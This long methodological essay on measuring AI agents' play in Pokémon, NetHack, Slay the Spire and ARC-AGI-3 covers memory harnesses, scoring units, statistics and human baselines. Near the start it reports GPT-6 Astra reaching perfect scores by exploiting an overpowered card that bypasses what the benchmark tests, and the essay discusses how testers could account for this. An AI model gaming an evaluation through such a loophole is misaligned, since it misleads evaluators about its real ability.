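The harness still leaves note-taking to the model, so the improvement probably comes mainly from the models. Epoch AI observes that more capable models write better notes and also gain more from practice. This doesn't prove that the notes cause the gain, since a more capable model may also make better use of the same notes. Swapping notes between two models would help separate the two explanations. If an older model improves when given a newer model's notes, then the quality of its own notes was limiting it.

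GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page listing the researcher's work. The best human player had used the same card, and earlier models had played it without exploiting its power. Because the card lets a player bypass much of the fatigue and travel that the game is supposed to test, the organisers banned it in September and removed it from the reference material. Other leading models scored about the same without it.

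Finding such a card is a poor basis for a learning score, even though we would ordinarily call it learning. An agent that finds the card in its first game can't improve because its score is already perfect, while one that finds it in its eighth seems to learn a great deal. Testers could keep the card and report the game in which each agent first exploited it.

### Memory in Slay the Spire

Anthropic reported in June that keeping files helped Fable 5 three times as much as Opus 4.8 in Slay the Spire. Fable 5 also reached the final act three times as often. The flat results from Earthborne Rangers came out a month later.

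These ratios don't show how large the improvement was. If the files had helped Opus 4.8 very little, three times that could still be a small improvement. A file can also help within one long game, by preserving the agent's plan when its context fills up, without teaching it anything for the next game. Separating these effects would require testing a copy of the agent that keeps its files during each game but loses them before the next.

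Slay the Spire is also an old game, and models start with a lot of knowledge about it. Its 2026 sequel leaves more for them to learn. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Astra wins 35% of games at the sequel's hardest setting, while the best people win an estimated 95%. That gap leaves enough room for practice to raise the win rate. The sequel would be a good test of learning from repeated play if testers compared agents that keep their notes for ten games with copies that start each game without notes.

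### A searchable log of everything

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a harness that appends every observation and action to a text file, along with the agent's short statement of its plan, rather than relying on the agent's notes. The harness never summarises or deletes anything. Some logs grew past 320,000 lines, but the agent is a coding agent, so it can run commands and write programs to find, for example, the last time its score changed without reading the whole file.

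Each agent played a "lifetime" of five NetHack games in a row. The control was the same coding agent without the log, though it could still save its own notes and programs. At the start of each new game, both agents received an instruction to use what they had learned. The figures below are the best progress in each lifetime's five games, averaged over lifetimes. BALROG measures progress by how often humans who get that far go on to win.

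| Model | Lifetimes per condition | With the log | Without the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 10 | 24.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 11.3% | 5.1% |

In the first game, when there were no earlier games to search, the log helped only modestly. The gap then widened, but a best-so-far score can widen a gap even if neither agent learns anything. If one agent has a 5% chance of a good game and another has 10%, the gap is 5 percentage points after one game. After five games, the chances of having had at least one good game are 23% and 41%, a gap of 18 points.

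The individual lifetimes are more persuasive. Several agents with the log scored below 5% in their first game or two and later reached 20% to 40%, while agents without it mostly stayed near the bottom. Averaging the scores separately for each game, from first to fifth, would show more clearly whether play improved. The experiment also lacks a control agent whose log the harness empties before every new game, so that it has the log's benefits within a game but not between games.

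On ARC-AGI-3's public set of invented puzzle games, the same log raised GPT-5.5's average score from 24.0% to 41.2%. The agent could use what it had learned on early levels to solve later ones, but it began each game with an empty log. The log made little difference in games where the current board shows nearly everything that matters, but in a maze game where the agent steers two blocks at once, the score rose from 34.2% to 100%.

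Fox and colleagues then took away the agent's tools to find out which mattered. The complete log was of little use when the agent couldn't search and analyse it. When GPT-5.5 could only read files, it scored 23.1% with the log, no better than the ordinary agent without one. Text search raised the score to 27.2%, and Python raised it to 38.3%. Adding tools for writing and editing files restored the full score of 41.2%.

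### Why the findings differ

Some tests stored the agent's notes, while others stored a full log of its play. An agent that writes notes has to guess what will matter later, and it loses any detail it leaves out. A full log lets it re-examine old evidence when it has a new question. In one puzzle, Fable 5 wrote a simulator of the game, replayed its recorded moves through it, and corrected a rule when the predicted boards didn't match the real ones. If it had kept only notes containing the mistaken rule, it would have had nothing to check the rule against.

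The early Earthborne Rangers agents had no full log to search. Epoch AI let them run code, which did not significantly improve their performance, but code is less useful without such a log. Adding one to EBR-bench would show how much of the July failure came from lost information.

Storage also made a large difference to Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3. With only its own notes, it scored as low as 17.5%, depending on the reasoning setting. When the harness also preserved its earlier reasoning, ARC Prize found that it scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

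Feedback is also noisier in some games than in others. ARC-AGI-3's games are deterministic, so a move that opens a door once will open it again from the same position, and an agent can learn a rule from a single observation. In a card game, a good deck can lose because of a bad draw. Suppose an agent completes two more objectives on average with one deck than with another, and its scores with each deck have a standard deviation of two. If it looked only at final scores, it would need about eight games with each deck to tell them apart with reasonable confidence, but EBR-bench allows only eight practice games in total.

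People need so few games because they learn from what happens during each one. A player who loses four cards to the same creature can see the mistake without waiting for the final score. The tester can read an agent's notes to check whether it learns the same way. A note on which obstacle caused most of the fatigue could improve the agent's next game, while "Scored 7 with this deck" is almost worthless after one game.

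The number of attempts seems to matter less. PRO-LONG's agents improved their best results over five games, while the July agents did not improve over thirty. Epoch AI also tried 18 games but dropped the longer runs because the extra practice had too little effect for its cost. Games differ greatly in length, though, and five games of NetHack took more than 24,000 actions on average. Doubao (2026) instead measures practice in time, with 134 tasks that each run for at least 12 hours. Neither more games nor more hours will help much if an agent stops experimenting early.

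### Learning the game or learning the map

In PRO-LONG's NetHack test, all five games in a lifetime start from the same random seed, the number from which NetHack generates its dungeon. An agent can therefore do better in the fifth game by remembering things that wouldn't help it in another dungeon, such as where the stairs are on the first level or what an earlier death taught it about the ruby potion.

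The opening level and the appearance of items will be the same in each game, but deeper levels may differ unless the tester fixes them separately. NetHack normally creates a deeper level when the player first arrives, using random numbers that depend partly on what has happened so far. The agent may well have learned general lessons from the log too, such as to gain strength before descending. The experiment can't show how much these lessons contributed and how much came from knowledge of the particular dungeon.

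EBR-bench has a milder version of this problem. The decks are shuffled, but the agent always plays the same five days and pursues the same 21 objectives. A note on where to find a particular mission helps in every later game, even though it would be useless in the rest of the campaign. The other 15 to 20 days would make a natural second test.

A tester can separate the two kinds of learning with three groups of agents, all scored on the same dungeon:

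| Group | Practice before the scored game |
|---|---|
| Same map | Four games in that dungeon |
| Other maps | One game in each of four other dungeons |
| No practice | None |

If the agents that practised in other dungeons beat those with no practice, they learned something about NetHack. If those that practised in the scored dungeon do better still, the extra gain comes from knowing that dungeon. The tester should repeat this with several scored dungeons, since a single dungeon might happen to reward one particular thing the agents learned.

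The same comparison would work in an unfamiliar Pokémon hack with several regions. The agent could practise in one region, then play another from a saved game with the same team as a copy that had not practised. A nuzlocke suits repeated play especially well because a lost run has to start again anyway. The tester would let the agent keep its notes after each failure and check whether its later runs got further than those of agents that started without notes. For the last few runs, the tester could switch to a version with different opponents. An agent that had learned only the first gym leader's attacks would then lose its advantage, but one that had learned to scout a gym and prepare before entering it would keep most of it.

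## Scoring and comparing runs

GPT-5 finished Pokémon Crystal in 9,517 steps and 202 hours, according to the news post *GPT-5 Conquers Pokémon Crystal & Google Translate Gets Gemini-Powered Upgrade*. Its successor, GPT-5.1, took almost as many steps (9,454) but only 108 hours, because it averaged 41 seconds per step instead of 76. Comparing the runs by step count alone would miss this difference in speed.

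### What each unit rewards

Milestones such as badges are the easiest unit to agree on. Ashok and colleagues detect each badge in their two ROM hacks by matching the message that appears when the player receives it, so their scoring doesn't depend on where a hack stores its data. Milestones measure how far an agent got but not how efficiently it got there. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 look equal by badges alone, despite very different step counts. Milestones are also unevenly spaced, so an agent near the exit of a long cave scores the same as one that has just entered. A tester can add milestones inside the long stretches and weight each by the time human beginners need to reach it.

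Counting model steps favors an agent that packs many button presses into each decision. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* reports 6,470 steps for GPT-5 and 18,184 for the older o3, but treats them as steps the character had to take, though the character walks much further. In *Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, where a step is a single input, human players needed 16,842 steps on average just to finish the events around Cerulean City, home of the second gym.

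Button presses are closer to a common unit. Fable 5 took 1,785 steps to reach its first badge in Hu's FireRed run, which come to about 5,900 presses. The human players in the reinforcement-learning paper beat the same gym leader in 5,403 inputs on average. So the agent seems to need a third as many actions as people when we count its steps, but about as many when we count its presses, although FireRed and Red aren't quite the same game. Counting presses rewards short routes but doesn't penalize an agent for thinking a long time before each press.

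Scoring runs by hours favors fast models and fast servers. *Gemini 2.5* prefers hours for comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smaller Flash, because Flash acts faster but needs more actions, and it advises readers to consider action counts alongside time or cost. Hours can also mislead because a run can finish sooner without being played well. The crowd in Twitch Plays Pokémon finished Red in about 392 hours, slightly less than Gemini 2.5 Pro's better run on the twin edition, by pressing buttons constantly.

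Comparisons between runs also depend on whether the game pauses while the model thinks. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes a September 2026 run of a 3D puzzle game that was paused in this way. A video edited to remove the pauses lasts about two hours.

Token counts measure how much text a model reads and writes, so rambling counts against it. But different companies' models divide text into tokens differently. Rereading a long history also adds cheap input tokens, and a single total doesn't separate these from output tokens.

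The cost of a run in dollars can be used to compare a small model that takes many steps with a large one that takes few. But that cost depends on who pays and when. Astra's Portal run would have cost $571.18 at OpenAI's list prices, but its organiser, CozyBlaze, had a $200 subscription that covered it. If testers publish token counts and the date, later readers can recalculate the cost at new prices.

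The reported cost of a run should include all the help the agent received, such as the coaching that Downing reports in Jev's $1.65 run. According to Mathiesen, in *Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, Jev "only knew where to go next because it had a guide".

Rankings can reverse depending on the unit used. In the PokéAgent race, Deepest needed fewer than half as many steps as Heatz but took three times as long. GPT-5 finished Red in fewer steps than Jev's 16,150 choices, but almost certainly cost far more. Karten and colleagues chose the order of their criteria in advance. They rank agents by the share of milestones reached, then by time, and use actions only to break ties. Other orders would be defensible, but a tester who chooses one after seeing the results can usually find a unit in which their favourite wins.

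### Comparing the finished Pokémon games

| Model | Game | Steps | Hours | Harness and intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | Blue | 106,505 | 813 | Zhang's; he changed it during the run and gave one hint |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run | Blue | 36,801 | 406.5 | Zhang's, fixed before the start |
| o3 | Red | 18,184 | — | GPT Plays Pokémon project |
| GPT-5 | Red | 6,470 | — | GPT Plays Pokémon project |
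| GPT-5 | Crystal | 9,517 | 202 | GPT Plays Pokémon project |
| GPT-5.1 | Crystal | 9,454 | 108 | GPT Plays Pokémon project; fairly light, with a map |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Crystal | 24,178 | About 425 | Zhang's; the model built some of its own tools |
| Fable 5 | FireRed | — | Just over 50 | Anthropic's; screenshots only, no map |
| Jev | Red | 16,150 choices | Under a week | Prepared options, a guide and a coach |

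The two Blue runs differed in more than the harness. The second run used a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and had the boulder helper from the start, whereas Zhang added the helper to the first run after Gemini had solved two of Victory Road's four puzzles. Its prompt told Gemini to play like a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game, which *Gemini 2.5* suggests did some harm. The second run also went through the Seafoam Islands, an optional dungeon that may be the hardest in the game. These last two changes probably slowed it down, so the other changes may have helped more than the halved time suggests. The runs show how much the whole project improved, but not how much of that came from the model.

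The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 on Red is better because the project and the game were the same. If the harness was also the same, the drop of almost two-thirds in steps is a fair but rough measure of GPT-5's advantage.

GPT-5 on Pokémon Red and Gemini on Pokémon Blue played nearly identical games, but their harnesses and the number of button presses per step differed. Their step totals therefore show only that one project needed fewer model decisions. Totals for Red and Crystal aren't comparable because Crystal is much longer. A Crystal run can also end at either the Champion, after eight badges, or a hidden opponent named Red, after sixteen. Gemini 3 Pro beat this opponent, so comparing its run with GPT-5.1's is fair only if steps in both are counted to the same point.

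The runs from 2026 are no easier to compare. Fable 5 played a remake without a map, and Jev isn't a language model. CozyBlaze says Astra's Portal run shouldn't count as a benchmark. The closest thing to a fair comparison of recent models is a benchmark from October 2026, which covers only the first stretch of Pokémon.

### SpeedrunBench

*SPEEDRUNBENCH* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) measures how quickly agents reach a goal in nine games. It counts frames, the still images a game displays (a Game Boy draws about 60 a second), and divides the count by the human world record. A score of 100% equals the record, and 400% means the agent took four times as long.

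| Genre | Games |
|---|---|
| Platform | Super Mario Brothers, Super Mario Land, SuperTux |
| Role-playing | Pokémon Blue/Red, Tuxemon |
| Racing | Mario Kart 64, SuperTuxKart |
| Maze | Astray |
| Strategy | Civilization I |

The goals are short, such as one level of Mario or the first Pokémon badge. SuperTux, Tuxemon and SuperTuxKart are open-source games that resemble famous ones but have much less written about them online.

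In the online setting, the agent looks at the screen and chooses its next action or a short sequence of actions. In the offline settings, it submits a complete list of inputs, written frame by frame. The benchmark replays the list and reports how many frames it took to reach the goal or, if it didn't reach it, how far it got. The agent then edits the list and tries again, usually for 200 turns. It starts either from scratch or from a "seed", a slow list that already reaches the goal.

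Three models won the first badge online:

| Player | Frames | Game time | Multiple of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human record | 40,435 | 11 minutes | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 | 45 minutes | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 283,474 | 79 minutes | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 | 133 minutes | 11.8 |

All three would have had the same score by badge count. Kimi K3 stalled early in the game, around the point where the professor hands over the Pokédex.

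Opus 5 took four times as long as the record holder to reach the first badge in Pokémon Blue, but the record holder had practised the route many times. In the PokéAgent race through the start of Pokémon Emerald, average players took 4.6 times as long as the top speedrunner. If the ratio is similar in Blue, Opus 5 needed about as much game time as an ordinary person. Records can also depend on a single trick. The Mario Kart 64 record uses a shortcut that skips most of the track, and no model used it.

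Under the ordinary offline budget, no agent matched the record in any game, and the best average was more than twice as slow as the record. Agents often did worse when they started from a seed. In SuperTux, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needed 1,918 frames with a list it wrote from scratch, but 9,428 when it started from a 9,498-frame seed, because it made only small edits to the bad route. When Fujinuma and colleagues let it test up to 200 lists per turn, it moved away from the seed's route and needed only 1,847 frames, within 7% of the record.

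The number of tries is therefore part of the result. GLM 5.2 came within 3% of the record in Super Mario Land after testing 220,000 lists over 114 hours. A limit of 200 turns with 200 tests each would allow only 40,000, so this run had a much larger budget than the SuperTux runs.

The offline Pokémon scores are a poor measure of most of the models. The seed was Opus 5's online run, and no model improved it by more than 1%, so every model got roughly Opus 5's score, about 395% of the record.

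Results varied more in Tuxemon, where GLM 5.3 shortened the seed by 6.9% and Grok 4.6 by 5.9%, while four of the ten models never submitted a list that reached the gym. The models' rankings in the two games correlated at −0.18. Fujinuma and colleagues conclude that results on a popular game don't predict results on an unfamiliar one, and they connect this with the popular game's presence in training data. With only ten models, though, the true correlation could be anything from about −0.7 to 0.5, and differences of under 1% in Pokémon are a poor basis for a ranking. Pairing a famous game with a similar but obscure one is a good idea, but the comparison needs a better pair of seeds.

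### What a few expensive runs can show

One completed run shows that the agent can finish under those conditions, but gives little information about how often it will. The usual 95% confidence interval for one success in one attempt includes true success rates as low as 2.5%. That lower limit rises to 48% for five successes in five attempts and to 69% for ten in ten. These figures assume that the tester reports every attempt. If the tester started ten runs and published only the one that finished, the evidence is one success in ten.

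In a forgiving game most competent agents finish eventually, so completion time matters more than success rate. The time from a single run can be far from typical. Claude Sonnet 4.5's slowest run to the first gym in the PokéAgent harness took over three times as long as its fastest. Luck partly averages out over a complete game, but not if one or two obstacles take up most of the run, as they did for Opus 4.5.

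The difference in seconds per step between the two Crystal runs is averaged over more than 9,000 steps, so it is almost certainly real, though some of it may come from faster servers. The near-tie in the number of steps is less reliable because there is only one run of each model. GPT-5.1 might usually need far fewer steps than GPT-5, or more.

When a tester can do only a few runs, giving both agents the same random seeds makes those runs more informative. Two NetHack agents then start in the same dungeons, so neither gets an easier set. If their scores in the same dungeon have correlation *ρ*, and each agent's scores have standard deviation *σ*, the variance of the average difference over *n* dungeons is 2*σ*²(1 − *ρ*)/*n*. With a correlation of 0.5, the tester needs half as many runs for the same precision as when each agent gets separate dungeons.

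Seeds help less in Pokémon, where random events depend on the timing of the player's inputs, so two runs from the same seed soon diverge. The tester can instead save the game just before each hard place and start ten short runs from every save. This takes much less time than ten complete games. The short runs don't show how an early mistake affects later play, so the tester still needs one or two complete runs.

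Many runs will end because the budget runs out. *Gemini 2.5* marks the end of such a run with an X on its charts and treats the time as a lower bound on when the agent would have reached the next milestone. Suppose three runs finish after 100, 120 and 150 hours, and the tester stops two others at 200. Averaging only the finished runs gives 123 hours, and counting the stopped runs as 200 gives 154. Both averages are too low, because the stopped runs would have taken more than 200 hours. The median of all five runs is 150 hours however long the stopped runs would have taken, so the tester should report the median and note that two of the five runs didn't finish.

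If runs stop at different times, testers can use all of them with the Kaplan–Meier method from medical statistics. Each time a run finishes, the tester multiplies the estimated share of unfinished runs by 1 − *d*/*n*, where *d* is the number that finished at that moment and *n* is the number still going just before it. If one of the stopped runs had instead been stopped at 110 hours, the estimated share still unfinished after 150 hours would be 4/5 × 2/3 × 1/2, or about 27%. The method works only if the reason for stopping is unrelated to how the run is going. Stopping runs when the agent looks hopeless would make it seem faster than it is, so testers must fix the budget in advance.

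Published figures often blur this distinction. In *Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, one trained agent completed the Cerulean stretch only 3% of the time, so its average of 37,938 steps describes a few lucky successes. Aigazine reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokemon Crystal in about 42,108 turns, but Quantum Zeitgeist reports that it had four badges when its race against Gemini 3 Pro ended. If the run stopped at 42,108 turns without finishing, Gemini 3 Pro's lead is larger than the "half the turns" that Aigazine reports.

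### Building a human baseline

Informal estimates of how long people take to finish a game vary too much to use as a baseline. Kotaku's *A New World Record For Beating Pokémon Red* puts a typical Pokémon game at 8 to 25 hours, while people usually compare Fable 5's 50-hour FireRed run with a figure of 30 hours. The run took less than twice as long as the longest of these estimates and more than six times as long as the shortest.

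A test of coping with the unfamiliar should compare the agent with people playing the game for the first time without a guide. What else they should know depends on the game. For a Pokémon hack, the fairest comparison is with Pokémon fans who have never seen the hack. A second group who have never played any Pokémon game would show how much knowing the series helps. A short quiz before the first session can screen out people who have played or watched the game.

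The human players should use the same copy of the game as the agent, with the same milestones and rules on saving, and software should record every input. They may take notes on paper, since the agent keeps notes, but they may not search the internet or ask friends. The tester counts only playing time but also logs breaks, because someone who returns after a week will have forgotten things.

Testers should treat people who give up the same way as agents whose budget ran out. Bored and stuck players are the most likely to quit, so dropping them from the results makes humans look faster than they are. Paying by the hour with a bonus for progress, as Epoch AI did for Earthborne Rangers, keeps more of them playing. Those who still quit because they are stuck also violate the Kaplan–Meier assumption, so testers should report their number separately.

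Human players' times vary a lot. In *Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, they had a mean of 5,403 steps and a standard deviation of 3,824 for the first gym, and a mean of 16,842 and a standard deviation of 7,413 for the Cerulean stretch. A tester would need about 50 players for the first gym and about 20 for the longer stretch to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the mean. At $30 an hour, 50 people playing for an hour and a half would cost $2,250, and 20 people playing a 30-hour game would cost $18,000. A tester who can't afford full games could have people play only the opening and a few saved games from later on. The median and the range of the middle half of the times are more useful than the mean, which a few very slow players can pull upwards.

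### What a report must state

Before anyone can compare a result with another, the report has to give:

- the game, its edition and language, any changes to it, and exactly where the run started and finished
- the model's version and reasoning setting
- a dated copy of the harness, with everything that a person changed, hinted or restarted during the run
- what the tester did to check whether the model already knew the game
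- what counts as a step, and the totals for steps and button presses
- hours of play, and whether the game paused while the model was thinking
- input, output and cached tokens for every model involved, including helpers and coaches, with the prices and their date
- the number of runs started, the seeds or saved games they used, and the result of each, including abandoned ones
- the number of defeats and retries
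- the budget, the rule for stopping, and how the score treats runs that reached the limit
- how many people the human figure comes from, what they knew beforehand, what help they had, and how many gave up

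## Judging the claim of general intelligence

A complete report of a run still leaves its readers to decide what the result means. Suppose an agent with a frozen harness has finished an undocumented Pokémon hack under nuzlocke rules in most of its runs. Someone who takes this as evidence of general intelligence is relying on an argument like this:

1. The agent had no preparation for this particular game.
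2. No player can win the game without planning and adapting.
3. The agent won.
4. Therefore, the ability it used is general.

An ability is general in this sense if it carries over to tasks for which nobody has prepared the model or its harness.

### Testing the premises

A claim that an agent had no preparation is never literally true. Fable 5 had already learned the rules of battle when it started Hu's Team Rocket hack, and even a newly written dungeon has keys and doors, which appear in every model's training data. But people also draw on prior experience. Commenters on *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* point out that adults who don't play video games often get stuck in the tutorial, because designers rely on conventions that regular players already know. It is fairer to require that the agent had no more preparation than the people it is compared with.

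The commenters disagreed about who those people should be. One suggested someone who, like the model, has read everything on the internet about the game. Another replied that this person should also have no hands or eyes. There may be no good choice for a famous game. The choice is easier for an unfamiliar game, because nobody has read about it, but the harness also has to contain nothing prepared for that game.

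Whether an agent must plan to win depends on how much it loses when it fails. In ordinary Pokémon, an agent can get a long way by trying again. The ARC Prize Foundation checked whether its own puzzle games could be won by luck. *ARC-AGI-3* describes programs that chose moves at random for up to a million steps. The studio required that these programs never finish any level after the first, which it makes easy on purpose. This test rules out wins by luck, but not wins by systematic search, the method Antithesis's system uses in NetHack.

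A defender of the argument can point out that a search program does plan, since it compares possible continuations and picks a good one. But its programmers supplied the method and a copy of the game to search in. A win shows that planning happened, but it could have happened during play, during training or while a person was writing the code. Only the premise about preparation limits the planning to the agent's own play.

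It is easy to check that an agent won if there is a public server or a full log, but harder to decide how much of the win to credit to the model. Jev, for example, finished Pokémon Red by choosing from prepared moves while another model coached it. If an agent is defined as a model plus its software, the win belongs to both. Any conclusion about general intelligence then also applies to both, including whatever knowledge of the game the developer put into the software.

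Even if all three premises hold, the agent has planned and adapted in only one unfamiliar game. Games have fixed rules and a short list of possible actions, and the screen usually shows whether an action worked. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, reasoning models can automate work in fields that they know a lot about and where their answers can be checked exactly. If that is their limit, an agent could play many games well and still do badly at a job where nobody finds out for months whether a decision was right. The agent's ability does seem at least somewhat general, since a chess program would have got nowhere in the hack. Showing that it is more general than that would require testing the agent on other kinds of tasks.

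### What specialist systems can win

Besides the race to the first gym, the PokéAgent Challenge had a battling track, in which agents played two-player battles on Pokémon Showdown, an open-source simulator. Battles involve no exploring. Each player brings a team of six whose details the opponent can't fully see at first, and on each turn both players choose at the same time from about nine actions. Karten and colleagues held separate contests under the rules of the first Pokémon games and those of the ninth generation, which allow far more possible teams.

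Eight agents qualified for the final tournament in each of the two contests, and none of the sixteen finalists was a language model. Thirteen were built on the organisers' reinforcement-learning programs, and the other three were independent programs that used reinforcement learning or search.

PA-Agent, which won under the first-generation rules, is a neural network that began by imitating human games. It then trained on games between models until human play made up only a tenth of its data. FoulPlay, the ninth-generation winner, searches through future turns and looks ten or more turns ahead when a line of play seems promising. It starts with a database of the attacks and items that people commonly give each Pokémon, and rules out possibilities as the battle goes on. For example, if a Pokémon moves first, FoulPlay can work out its minimum speed. FoulPlay won its final by 50 games to 14.

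Winning alone doesn't show generality, even when the game demands planning. FoulPlay meets the requirement of planning and adapting by looking ahead and adjusting to its opponent, but it couldn't walk out of the player's bedroom in Pokémon Red. Its wins, like those of the hand-written NetHack bots, are evidence of its author's expertise.

The contest probably made language models look worse at battling than they were, because players had 60 to 90 seconds and agents that ran short of time switched to simpler methods or lost. The organisers have since added a ranking with almost unlimited time. They still describe the specialists as far ahead, but the language models they tested date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may have caught up. A language model could still be more general than FoulPlay even if it lost every battle to it.

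### Arguing from failure

The reverse argument is that a generally intelligent agent could learn a children's game without preparation, so an agent that is still lost in an early cave after days of play isn't generally intelligent. This argument works only if the agent could see the game properly and control it.

People also fail at Pokémon for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. One commenter on *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* couldn't get out of the first room at the age of eight or nine, because the player has to stand on a carpet and press down to leave. Another, at about six, had a Japanese copy before the American release but couldn't read Japanese. The child played reasonably well from knowledge of other Pokémon games until a character blocked a bridge and presumably explained how to get past. The child eventually gave up and waited for the American version,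 but this doesn't show that the child couldn't plan.

The first of these commenters suggested judging Claude's vision, memory and "executive function" (its ability to set and manage goals) separately. On this view, Claude's poor memory might have hidden that it could already manage goals as well as people do.

*DiG-bench* (2026) offers some evidence about the role of vision. It rebuilt five of the public ARC-AGI-3 games with short strings of text in place of the coloured grids. People needed fewer moves than models in the original games, but not in the text versions. Five games are a small sample, and the copies aren't exact because some of the original puzzles are about space. The text versions may therefore have been easier to reason about as well as easier to read. Still, a model that wastes moves on a picture but not on a text version of the same puzzle probably doesn't have a general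 problem with discovering rules.

An unfamiliar format can also hide what a model knows. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) asked models to diagnose real patient cases from the patient's history, examinations and test results. Models without specialised training scored poorly at first. Wang and Heckel then trained them on a single example with its answer, followed by the test questions without answers, rewarding a model when its answer matched the one it gave most often. Accuracy rose to about the level of human doctors. One worked example can't teach much medicine, so the models must already have known most of what they needed.

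A game tester can borrow this idea by letting the agent practise the controls in a different game before the real test. A failure is better evidence of a general weakness if it persists after such practice, even when the agent has an accurate text description of the screen, reliable notes and plenty of time. But the tester shouldn't keep adding help until the agent succeeds, because then no failure could count against it.

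### The claims of March 2025

In early March 2025, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was walking in circles in Pokémon's Mt. Moon, several people drew conclusions about artificial general intelligence (AGI). One essay in *Culture War Roundup for the week of March 3, 2025* was titled "Claude AI playing Pokemon shows AGI is still a long ways off". Its writer asked how anyone could expect language models to do office work if they couldn't play a basic game. In *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, Julian Bradshaw wrote more cautiously that forecasts of AGI within two years seemed to require "some new paradigm".

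Some of the predictions in these discussions were specific enough to check.

| Prediction in March 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI will finish Pokémon Red within three months | Gemini finished the twin edition, Blue, in May 2025, with a changing harness and one hint |
| The chance is below 50% that, by the end of 2025, a general AI will play Pokémon like a child, without long pauses, and do as well in similar games | It didn't happen. Models finished several Pokémon games, but slowly and with maps, and the best-known runs were all in Pokémon |
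| It would be surprising if language models didn't play flawlessly in three years | Still open. Fable 5 finished FireRed from screenshots in June 2026, in just over 50 hours |

The essay's writer made the second prediction and was right about 2025. The writer also expected a general game-playing AI "at some point in the next decade", which is less pessimistic than the title suggests. But later events count against the essay's explanation that language models were missing a large part of what a human brain does. About fifteen months later, a language model finished a Pokémon game without a map. Bradshaw himself later credited Claude's first complete game to the combined effect of small improvements, which suggests that a new paradigm wasn't needed, at least for Pokémon.

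The inference from skill at Pokémon to skill at paid work proved the least reliable. By April 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* described coding tools such as Claude Code as commercially successful, but Claude still hadn't finished Pokémon Red. A model could evidently be useful to programmers and still get lost in the game. Programming avoids some of the problems that held Claude back in Pokémon, because code is text and a programmer can run it to check it.

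One commenter on Bradshaw's post called Claude's performance "convincing evidence" that language models were far from AGI, but predicted that a lab would eventually solve the game. The commenter planned to explain that success by pointing out that the training data included discussions of how to do it and that the harness kept the model on track. This explanation fits much of what happened in 2025. It fits Fable 5's run less well because the harness supplied no map, although Fable 5 may have remembered the route.

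If failure counts as strong evidence against generality, success should count as at least some evidence for it. People who doubt a test can avoid counting only the failures by saying in advance which result would change their minds. The essay does this by asking for similar results in other game series.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

These disputes partly come from different ideas of what intelligence is. François Chollet (2019), who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at a task is the wrong thing to measure. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, a developer can "buy" almost any level of skill, so a high score may say little about the system's own ability to generalise. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the details, his formula averages the following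 over a range of tasks:

(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalising is difficult when the test differs a lot from anything the system has practised. Only knowledge and experience that help with the task count in the denominator, so a model isn't penalised in an unfamiliar dungeon for having read unrelated text such as cookery books. By this measure, a program that masters Slay the Spire after 13.8 million games is less intelligent than a person who becomes just as good after a few hundred, if both began with similar knowledge.

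Chollet's view favours unfamiliar games because testers can adjust for prior experience only if they know how much a player has. Nobody can say how much a language model learned about Pokémon Red in training. In a new game, every player has little prior experience, so testers can compare players directly by how quickly they learn. EBR-bench similarly scores learning as the gain from eight practice games.

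ARC-AGI-3 turns the theory into a number. As *Schema* (2026) sets out, an agent that finishes a level gets the credit

min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²)

where *h* is the number of actions in the human baseline, taken from people playing for the first time, and *a* is the agent's number. Later levels count for more, with the sixth worth six times as much as the first. Credit for fast levels can't make up for unfinished ones. An agent that matches people on the first three of six levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or 29%.

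Because the formula squares the ratio, it heavily penalizes agents that use more actions than people do. An agent that finishes every level with twice as many actions as people scores 25%, and one that uses ten times as many actions scores 1%. A score near zero can therefore come from an agent that finishes every level very inefficiently or from one that finishes almost none.

The formula also has no term for prior knowledge. In Hu's FireRed run, Fable 5 needed about 5,900 button presses to earn the first badge, while people in a study of Pokémon Red averaged 5,403. The formula would give Fable 5 about 84%. That is a high score for learning, but Fable 5 already remembered much of the route. ARC-AGI-3 can leave out prior knowledge only because its designers restricted the games to ideas that everyone has, such as objects, simple geometry and gravity. A tester who uses the formula for a role-playing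 game needs a game that is unfamiliar to the agent.

The formula also ignores how much an agent thinks. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that time, computation and risk are resources too, but its designers chose to count only actions in the game.

### The case for breadth

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary on Chollet written as a dialogue, accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of that. A doctor who can no longer learn new skills but still diagnoses a thousand different illnesses is doing something intelligent.

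The main alternative is to judge a system by the range of things it can do. In 2007, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula adds up an agent's success in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Here *V* is how well agent *π* does in environment *μ*, and *K* is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments count for more. One strange dungeon adds only a single term to the sum. Nobody can calculate the total, because there is no general way to find the shortest program. Unlike Chollet's measure, the formula rewards success regardless of how much practice the agent needed beforehand.

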